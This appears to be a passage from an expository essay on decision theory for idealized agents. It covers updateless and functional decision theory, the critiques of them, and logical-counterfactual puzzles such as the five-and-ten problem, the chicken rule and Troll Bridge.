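One way around the problem is to measure exploitability at a single moment. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) does this for language models, using a finite set of ordinary sentences. It treats the model's probabilities as prices and measures the largest profit a trader could guarantee with a portfolio of at most one share in total. If a model gives 0.6 both to a sentence and to its negation, a trader who sells half a share of each receives 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whichever is true, making 10 cents. If it gives 0.7 to one phrasing of a claim and 0.5 to another, buying half a share of the second and selling half a share of the first also guarantees 10 cents. Restricting the trader to simpler classes of portfolio measures how much weaker traders could exploit the model. The method can be applied to a model as it is today, but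 only for sentences whose logical relations someone has already worked out.

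## Choosing actions or choosing policies

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't act on them. To act, an agent needs a decision theory, which is a rule for choosing among actions. Under the usual rules, the agent chooses one action at a time, based on what it has observed. The agent can instead choose a policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make. Researchers began to have agents choose policies because of a small counterexample involving two copies of the same agent.

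### Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging

Philosophers mostly argue about two decision theories. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would bring about. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the value of an action A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), summed over the hypotheses K,

where each K specifies how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. Evidential decision theory judges an action as news, so an action can gain value by being a sign of something good that it doesn't cause.

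Evidential and causal decision theory give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take a closed box, or take both the closed box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Under evidential decision theory, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the player should take one. Causal decision theory treats the contents of the closed box as fixed, because the player's choice can't change them. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the player should take both.

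If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, evidential decision theory recommends taking both instead of one. A player who can see the million learns nothing more about it by choosing, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. But most players who find the million are those who would leave the $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory to explain why one should take one box. The agent treats its choice as the result of an abstract computation that the predictor has also worked out, so the choice and the prediction match. But the agent still takes its observations into account before choosing, which costs it money in a problem that, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009.

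In Nesov's problem, the counterfactual mugging, an imaginary and very reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads and Omega asks for the money. For an agent that starts with $100, the averages over both sides of the coin are

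paying: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
refusing: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100.

An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay, because it has seen heads and can no longer win anything. Before the toss, it would have wanted to commit to paying. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this work appeared, calls this dynamic inconsistency. It adds that if Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent, a causal decision theorist will commit to paying only before the scan, while an evidential decision theorist will do so until it sees the coin.

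### Updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky was slow to publish his theory, so the programmer Wei Dai tried to construct one from ideas in the forum's discussions. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai described what people later called updateless decision theory, or UDT. The agent is a program, S. Its input, X, contains all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output, Y. It treats the universe as another program, or a list of possible programs, that runs S as a part. For each possible Y, it considers how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, it picks the Y that maximizes

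EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over the possible histories E of those programs.

M(X, Y, E) is the probability of the history E if the agent returns Y on input X. Dai called the source of these probabilities the agent's "mathematical intuition". He did not specify how it worked, because nobody then had a good theory of uncertainty about the results of computations.

The agent never discards a possible world because of something it has seen. In the counterfactual mugging, it receives the input "heads" but still counts the run of the world-program in which the coin lands tails, because Omega's prediction in that run depends on what S does with the input "heads". The agent pays if paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

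Observations still affect what the agent does. In another of Dai's examples, it forecasts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and wants its forecasts to score well. If the first ball is red, its best forecast for a second red ball is 4/9, as in ordinary probability theory, because that forecast scores best across all the orders of drawing that start with red.

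Ignoring the observation can also save money. Suppose a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to treat. Omega sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by sending $100. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, since paying is a sign that there are no termites. On average, such an owner loses $100 to termites and $99 to Omega. An owner who never pays loses only the average of $100 to termites.

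| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one |
| Newcomb's problem, with the million in view | Takes both boxes | Takes both | Takes one |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Termite letter | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

### Two copies that must differ

In February 2010, Dai found a problem that his theory apparently couldn't solve. Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

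Copy 1 has to consider what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, so both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, so both options are worth $10 and copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. Neither assumption leads the copies to choose different options.

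Dai had assumed, without saying so, that the best overall strategy would emerge if the agent chose the best output for each input separately. Lakatos would have called this a hidden lemma. Dai's repair was to write the missing step into the definition. The new version, UDT 1.1, puts its input aside and considers every map f from inputs to outputs. It finds the map f* that maximizes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

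and only then returns f*(X). The original theory became UDT 1.0.

| Map | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Maps 3 and 4 are equally good, but both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way. If they settle on map 3, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

The difficulty goes beyond breaking ties. In an example from the LessWrong article, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.1 always chooses the $20. A UDT 1.0 agent may believe that its simulated counterpart will choose $10 with probability p, regardless of its own choice. Choosing $10 then has an expected value of $10p, and choosing $20 has an expected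 value of $20(1 − p), so the agent chooses $10 if p is above 2/3.

A reader objected that UDT 1.0 doesn't force Dai's symmetry on the agent, because the theory doesn't specify the agent's mathematical intuition. Suppose copy 1 believes that copy 2 will choose B regardless, and copy 2 believes that copy 1 will choose A regardless. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both beliefs are true. Another reader called this cheating, because one can make an agent do anything, even the worst thing possible, by choosing its beliefs.

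The first reader then tried to derive the beliefs from three general conditions. Each copy must be certain what would follow from each output, and must receive the payoff it expects. Its belief about the output it doesn't choose must match what would happen if only its own output changed. In Dai's game, only two sets of beliefs meet these conditions, and both lead the copies to choose differently. A UDT 1.0 agent can therefore succeed if something selects the same set for both copies. But the conditions are too weak for the game with $10 and $20, because an agent that says $10 and is sure its counterpart will too meets all three.

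How much UDT 1.1 fixes also depends on how the agent reasons. A comment on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, an essay about players who share one utility function, describes a game in which an experimenter tells each of two players which button to press. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. A UDT 1.0 agent that acts only on proofs can't easily prove what obeying would earn, because that depends on the other player, who may have received a different instruction. Someone replied that obeying is still better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. In fact, obeying earns at least $100 and disobeying at most $100, whatever one believes about the other player. An agent that uses probabilities therefore has no difficulty here, although it can still fail in the game with $10 and $20.

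### The same fault in functional decision theory

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory (FDT) as a general theory of rational choice. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function gave a certain output, and accounts for everything else that computes the same function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* illustrates the idea with a calculator. If someone correctly predicts that it will show 76 for 34 + 42, the prediction doesn't cause the answer, but both depend on the addition function. Similarly, two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma compute the same function, so under FDT they should cooperate.

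*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* changes the prisoner's dilemma slightly. After the copying, one twin learns that it is the guard and the other learns that it is the inmate. Each twin is equally likely to get either role. The guard always does a little better than the inmate would in the same position.

| Inmate | Guard | Inmate's payoff | Guard's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
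| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Defects | Defects | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the 2017 paper's formula, the guard should consider changing FDT's output for the observation "I am the guard". The inmate acts on FDT's output for a different observation. Changing one output needn't change the other, so the guard treats the inmate's action as fixed. Defecting then gains the guard 2 points if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate's gains are the same, so both defect and average −0.5. If they had followed the policy of cooperating in either role, they would have averaged 3.5.

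Even if both outputs depend on a deeper computation that the twins share, the formula makes the agent intervene on its own output. This cuts the link between that output and anything upstream, so the shared computation and the other twin's output don't change. An agent that knew it was about to enter this game would want to switch to UDT 1.1. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who had criticized causal decision theory because agents who follow it would want to replace it.

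A commenter replied that a footnote in the 2017 paper already mentions a version of FDT that returns a policy, and that this version escapes the problem. The essay now carries a correction limiting its criticism to the formulas in the paper. The longer definition was already in print, which answers Downing's question of why it didn't come first, although the correction resembles monster-barring. The paper's main text still repeated a mistake that Dai had found and fixed seven years earlier. In the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, one participant found it mystifying that FDT had gone back to UDT 1.0.

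### What it costs to choose a policy

UDT 1.1 requires an expected outcome for each policy, which ordinary probabilities don't supply. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, an agent may receive $1,000, and if it does, it can dance. Dancing is embarrassing, so the money is worth only $900 to an agent that dances. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that it gets no money, 0.4 that it gets the money and dances, and 0.1 that it gets the money and doesn't dance. Dancing doesn't affect whether the money arrives, so the agent ought to plan not to dance, which is worth $500 on average instead of $450.

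The obvious way to evaluate a policy is to suppose that the sentence describing it is true. Supposing "if I get the money, I dance" rules out only the case in which the agent gets the money and doesn't dance. The chance of the money becomes 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so the policy seems to be worth $400. Supposing "if I get the money, I don't dance" rules out the more likely case in which the agent gets the money and dances. The chance of the money then falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, so the policy seems to be worth $167. The agent therefore plans to dance, because the policy of not dancing looks like evidence that it won't get the money.

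Another method sets the probability of dancing given the money to 1 or 0 and changes nothing else. This gives the correct figures of $450 and $500, but it fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the policy does affect the chance of seeing a million dollars. The method leaves that chance unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving the agent beliefs about what its code would do on inputs it doesn't receive. "If I saw the money, I would dance" can then be true even in a world without money. Its truth is unrelated to the money in the first problem but correlated with the money in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor examines the code. The agent gets both problems right, but only if someone supplies the correlations. *The Happy Dance Problem* acknowledges that this is almost as mysterious as listing the probability of everything given every policy.

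A commenter also objected that an updateless agent would presumably never dance, so it is odd for it to expect to. The reply was that an agent with a fixed starting point might be wrong about itself, and that this mistake can sustain itself. If the agent is almost certain that it dances whenever it gets the money, not dancing seems to ensure that it gets no money. The agent could choose among self-confirming sets of beliefs, but it would then need an account of what follows from choosing each one.

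The number of policies is also a problem. Suppose an agent acts ten times, choosing between two actions each time, and makes one of two possible observations between consecutive actions. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, or about 10³⁰⁸. If the environment can respond to the whole policy, it might reward exactly one of these and punish all the others, so no shortcut works in every case.

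In March 2024, a researcher who had been helping Demski formalize UDT blamed this generality for the lack of progress and began to set out a more modest theory, UDT 1.01. It excludes most possible environments, returns to choosing actions one at a time, and aims for a fairly good policy that no small change would improve. UDT 1.01 deliberately leaves out coordination between different situations, which UDT 1.1 was designed to secure, so that a computer might be able to run it.

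Choosing each action separately does no harm if the total payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one choice. The payoff in Dai's game is not such a sum. Let x be 1 if copy 1 chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, and define y the same way for copy 2. Each copy gets 10(x + y − 2xy) dollars, and the best value of x depends on y because of the xy term.

Commitments cause further trouble when agents have different goals. In the LessWrong article, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. If he steals something small, under causal decision theory she would let it go, since revenge would only leave her worse off. Under UDT she might carry out the threat, because people rarely steal from someone who does. But Bob could commit first to stealing no matter what she threatens.

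A game that Dai devised for two agents with different preferences shows the danger. If one chooses D and the other chooses C, the first gets 5 and the second gets 4. If they choose alike, both get nothing. Each would like to commit to D, but if both do, neither gets anything. Researchers call this a commitment race. Winning it needn't depend on committing earlier in time, since these agents predict each other by calculation. An agent that works out that the other is committed to D does best to choose C, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

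### Blackmail and a bomb

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and Schwarz published his objections on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one case, a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone who can escape by paying $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. According to FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and no choice can undo that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

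Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow FDT end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who follow causal decision theory lose $1 and those who follow FDT are ruined. FDT does better only if one also counts the blackmail its followers avoid, and someone who set out to punish them could reverse even that advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair, but Schwarz thinks they defined fairness to suit their theory.

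In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A commenter argued that such cases are contradictory if the predictions are perfect. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only reliable predictions.

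Schwarz also suggests that changing what an agent wants can provide most of the benefits of FDT. In his prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who both stay silent serve one year each, and two who both confess serve five each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose one of them cares equally about both sentences. If the other stays silent, the total is two years for staying silent and ten for confessing. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way, so staying silent is never worse. A causal decision theorist who cared this way would cooperate, and one with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

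Schwarz asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different output in one problem should hold fixed what FDT outputs in another. In the guard and inmate dilemma, the twins defect if they hold the other output fixed and may cooperate if they don't. The policy version avoids this choice by selecting all the outputs together. But it doesn't resolve the blackmail case, where it still recommends that the victim refuse.

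MacAskill's *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019) presents a case with higher stakes, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. She would have put no bomb there if she had expected the agent to take the left box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and nobody else is left in the universe.

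FDT tells the agent to take the left-hand box and burn. This is the better plan before the prediction is made, because an agent who plans to take the left-hand box has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying, while one who plans to take the other is almost certain to lose $100. Even if dying were as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the first plan would cost only a trillionth of a dollar on average. MacAskill objects that FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

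Defenders of FDT generally accept that the agent should take the left-hand box. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tries to refute MacAskill's critique, including his claim that this recommendation is bizarre. Defenders usually argue that we should judge a way of deciding by how well it does across all the cases it might meet, weighted by their probability at the start. By that standard, the agent in the story has been extraordinarily unlucky. MacAskill and Schwarz argue that the agent should choose between the options it actually has.

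Nobody defended UDT 1.0 in this way when the two copies received nothing. Dai wanted the agent to find the strategy with the highest expected utility, and it had failed to do so. In the Bomb case, FDT meets its defenders' standard but the critics reject that standard, so a better formula can't settle the disagreement.

### Dai's list of open problems

Dai also had doubts about UDT 1.1. In 2011 he tried to solve some of its problems with a version called UDT2, but in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* he writes that he isn't very happy with it. By 2023 he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest in FDT if its authors had presented it as evidence of how puzzling decision theory is rather than as a clear advance. He then listed seven problems.

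One issue concerns indexical values, which are preferences about oneself in particular. Before the twins learn their roles, each values the guard's payoff and the inmate's equally, and cooperation looks best. A twin that cares only about itself would prefer to defect and get 6 once it learns that it is the guard. UDT avoids this change of mind by giving the agent preferences only about how the whole world goes. That may suit a machine whose designers can choose its values, but people seem to care about themselves in particular.

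When people disagree about how to reason from the fact that they exist, UDT also treats the disagreement as a difference in preference. Dai asks whether this is right, and where such preferences would come from. Another problem is that UDT assumes agents know their own source code and can reason about it mathematically. Humans can't do this, so it isn't clear how they should judge whether their decisions are correlated with anyone else's.

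Some of the problems involve other agents. Dai finds game theory more confusing for UDT agents than for causal decision theorists, and he thinks it is unclear how an agent could ignore the results of its own calculations to stay out of commitment races. He also imagines a large population of UDT agents that includes a few causal decision theorists, whom nobody can identify. The agents meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. If 99 percent follow UDT, the UDT agents do best by cooperating, since most of the players they meet will choose as they do. With Schwarz's prison terms, they serve an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 years, while the causal decision theorists confess and serve an average of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 years. The UDT agents would do worse by confessing, since everyone would then serve five years, but their cooperation lets the minority do better at their expense.

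The last problem is defining what would follow if the agent's program gave an output that it doesn't give. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven problems. UDT 1.01, which came the following year, mainly addresses a different problem, finding a good policy with limited computing power.

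## What would happen if a fixed program acted differently

The last of Dai's problems arises for any agent that is a program. A deterministic program with a given input has exactly one output. If it returns A, then "it returns B" is false in the same way that "2 + 2 = 5" is false, yet the agent has to work out what would follow from B to decide against it. A statement about what would follow from such a falsehood is called a logical counterfactual. Ordinary logic can't separate good logical counterfactuals from bad ones, because everything follows from a contradiction, but people still find some of them sensible. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The statement that the cryptography protecting the internet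 would fail if P = NP would still seem right even after a proof that P ≠ NP.

### Graphs and proofs

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), a longer paper by the same two researchers, described two ways to make such reasoning precise. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Causal decision theory uses a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, and then changes only that action. The agent therefore defects, even though the two programs must act the same way.

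The first formalization adds a node to the graph for the algorithm that both programs run. Changing that node changes both actions, so the agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. But nobody knows how to draw the graph from a description of the world. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even when another machine runs it in a different programming language. An opponent might copy the agent 80 percent of the time and do the opposite otherwise. To calculate that cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, the agent needs a graph showing that the opponent depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. An opponent that relies on a rough model of the agent is even harder to represent, because its code may not contain the agent's algorithm.

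The second formalization replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The world is a program that contains the agent. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and checks, for each action, whether Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome follows". It returns the first action for which such a proof exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, there is no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3, but there is one that cooperating leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. Nobody has to locate the agent's copies beforehand, because the proof search identifies them. The procedure needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so no computer could run it. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this because they wanted to define the best choice, not write a practical program.

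The procedure still fails as a definition. Suppose High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and someone asks which action is best for a program that always returns Low. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't return Medium, so it proves "if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3", because the condition is false. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the best action.

An agent can also find correct proofs and still do badly. Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to LessWrong, devised a game in which a person and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. A person who knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

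### Five dollars or ten

The agent that took a $5 bill over a $10 bill, in the example of an offended intuition, went wrong much as the procedure that recommended Medium did. Researchers call its situation the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their version cheats slightly, since the agent needs a proof to take the five but takes the ten by default. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) removes the default. Its agent goes through a list of possible payoffs for each bill and records the first one that provably follows from taking that bill. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. Suppose it checks $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten.

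1. Arithmetic proves "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5", so the agent records $5 for the five.
2. Suppose arithmetic also proves "the agent takes the five".
3. Arithmetic then proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, and therefore proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0".
4. The agent checks that sentence first, so it records $0 for the ten.
5. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the five.

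This reasoning can be carried out within arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if the sentence "the agent takes the five" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is provable, so the supposition in step 2 holds and the agent takes the five. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking the ten would bring nothing, and that proof works only because the agent rejects the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and the problem remains even if the agent thinks for longer.

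The result depends on the order of the search. If the agent first checked whether taking the ten yields $10, it would find the ordinary proof and take the ten. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first would also be safe in this simple case, but Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, explains how the spurious proof can become the shorter one. If the world-program does a long calculation before paying out the larger sum, the ordinary proof has to follow the calculation and gets longer. The spurious proof doesn't depend on that branch, so it stays about the same length.

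In Slepnev's own example, an agent receives its proofs from a separate program. That program searches for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The agent checks the proof, which is valid, and takes the worse action. An agent can therefore choose badly even if it accepts only valid arguments.

A real agent can't be certain what it will do, if only because its hardware may fail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty often doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same argument, conditional on facing it. Uncertainty about hardware can also make the alternatives look absurdly bad. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects that such damage would also make it do many other foolish things, so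 going right looks disastrous. If it always goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a repair, which appeared in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Before considering payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this the chicken rule. As long as arithmetic proves only true sentences, the agent never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proven sentence false. Arithmetic therefore can't prove that the agent leaves the ten, and the spurious argument fails.

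The search that Soares and Fallenstein described has a similar protection when it evaluates itself. If arithmetic proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would also prove that this action led to the best outcome on the list. The search starts with the best outcome, so it would choose either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that provably led to the same outcome. In the second case, the agent would really get that outcome.

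Benson-Tilsen proved that agents like his need something like the chicken rule to guarantee the best available payoff. The only search order that guarantees it checks the highest possible payoff first for every action, which has the same effect as the rule. He still didn't consider the rule a satisfactory solution. The agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. In one framework, a rule of taking any action with probability 0 might only raise that action's probability to an infinitesimal.

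### Short proofs as a guide

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant proposed a test for logical counterfactuals based on proof length. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is what would really follow from φ. His reasoning was that a proof exploiting the falsity of φ should usually be longer than one tracing its consequences. Most participants thought the conjecture must be false, and after many failed attempts to refute it, they began calling it the Trolljecture. Garrabrant left "what would really follow" undefined, since a definition would have solved the problem they were working on. Any counterexample would therefore have to appeal to intuition.

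Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015) describes an agent with two actions. The first yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The second yields 5. The agent takes the first action if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so would yield 10, and otherwise takes the second. Peano arithmetic proves that the agent would get 0 if it took the first action, even though that action would seem to yield 10, since Peano arithmetic is presumably consistent.

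To see why, suppose the agent takes the first action and gets 10. Given its code, it must have found a proof that the first action pays 10. Arithmetic can verify that the search succeeded, so arithmetic also proves that the agent takes the first action and therefore gets 10. The agent can get 10 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that. (The theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.) Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, and the agent gets 0, contrary to what we supposed.

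There is no proof that the first action would yield 10, so the conjecture implies that if the agent took that action, it would get 0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent. The result is the same if the agent considers only proofs up to length n. Since the agent never takes the first action, arithmetic can prove both the right answer, 10, and the wrong answer, 0. The length of the proof of 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, while any proof of 10 must be longer than n, because the agent would act on a shorter one.

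Eisenstat traced the problem to the inference from the action back to the proof search that must have caused it. The inference is logically valid, but people considering what an action would lead to don't usually revise the past to explain the action. Causal graphs prevent this inference by cutting the arrows that lead into the action, but nobody had a good way to do the same in logic.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to rescue the conjecture by adding the consistency of arithmetic as a premise. This premise contradicts the supposition that the agent takes the first action, so both answers are provable, but now the right one has the shorter proof. Given consistency, the payoff of 10 follows directly from the world-program's code, while a proof of the wrong answer has to use Gödel's theorem. The post now opens with a notice that Eisenstat has refuted this version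 too. *Counterfactual Induction* built proof length into a variant of logical induction that gives definite answers about impossible worlds but needs something more general than ordinary probabilities.

### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat also devised a problem in which the chicken rule works against the agent. Demski presented it in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses for a foolish reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff.

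Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose arithmetic proves X, and suppose that the agent crosses. The agent can prove that staying gets it 0, so it must also have found a proof that crossing gets it at least 0. Arithmetic has now derived two different payoffs from crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. It follows that "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" is provable too, since its condition is false. That proof makes the agent cross, and arithmetic can prove this. Arithmetic therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Arithmetic has shown that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem it proves X, and the agent stays.

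A commenter noticed that Demski's original proof applied Löb's theorem under the assumption that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. This is a local counterexample in Lakatos's sense, since it refutes a step of the proof but not the conclusion. The proof can be repaired by assuming first that X is provable and only then that the agent crosses, as above.

In this first version, Demski objected to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure. He didn't object to its decision to stay off the bridge. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it may well have to stay off a bridge that is safe only if that logic is consistent.

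An agent that uses probabilities should be able to weigh the risk. If it thought there was a 1 percent chance of being blown up, the expected utility of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski's second agent gives every provable sentence a probability of 1. If it gives an action a probability of 0, it takes that action, as the chicken rule requires. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and if the two are tied, it stays. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

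Suppose X is provable and the agent crosses. The agent was certain that crossing would bring −10, so it can't have crossed to gain utility. The chicken rule must have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, and the agent stays. It would stay even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001, because it treats the explosion as certain and any loss is worse than 0.

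Forcing the agent to explore by crossing at random now and then doesn't help if the troll also counts that as a foolish reason.

| Agent | How it might cross without good reason | When the troll blows up the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on proofs | Its theory is inconsistent and proves anything | If it crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent |
| Uses probabilities | It gives crossing a probability of 0 | If it crosses under the chicken rule |
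| Explores | It crosses at random | If it crosses while exploring, or arithmetic is inconsistent |

Demski reports that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. A simple learning program that doesn't reason logically can do better if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe. The agents that reason logically seem to need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule also makes possible the proof that stops them from crossing.

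### Is the agent wrong to stay?

One objection is that the proof depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does in a tie. Demski replied that the troll can be changed to match, so that if the agent crosses in a tie, the troll blows up the bridge in a tie. Readers also objected that no real agent is certain of everything provable. Demski answered that the agent only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A commenter pointed out that Löb's theorem concerns provability by proofs of any length, whereas a real agent can search only finitely many proofs. Demski referred to a bounded version of the theorem, which he thought would be enough with some further assumptions, although a limited search might miss the proof.

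Other readers thought the agent was right. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved that it is consistent, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski compared this reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player decides against the move because only bad players endanger their queens, and a bad player would bungle the checkmate.

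The reader replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably think this way. Demski conceded that a move that looks foolish for other reasons can be a sign of more mistakes. He objected only to a player who thinks the move is foolish solely because of the mistakes it supposedly predicts. He also allowed that the agent that acts on proofs might be closer to the sensible player. He still thought the agent that uses probabilities was completely wrong, because it had no independent reason to be certain of disaster.

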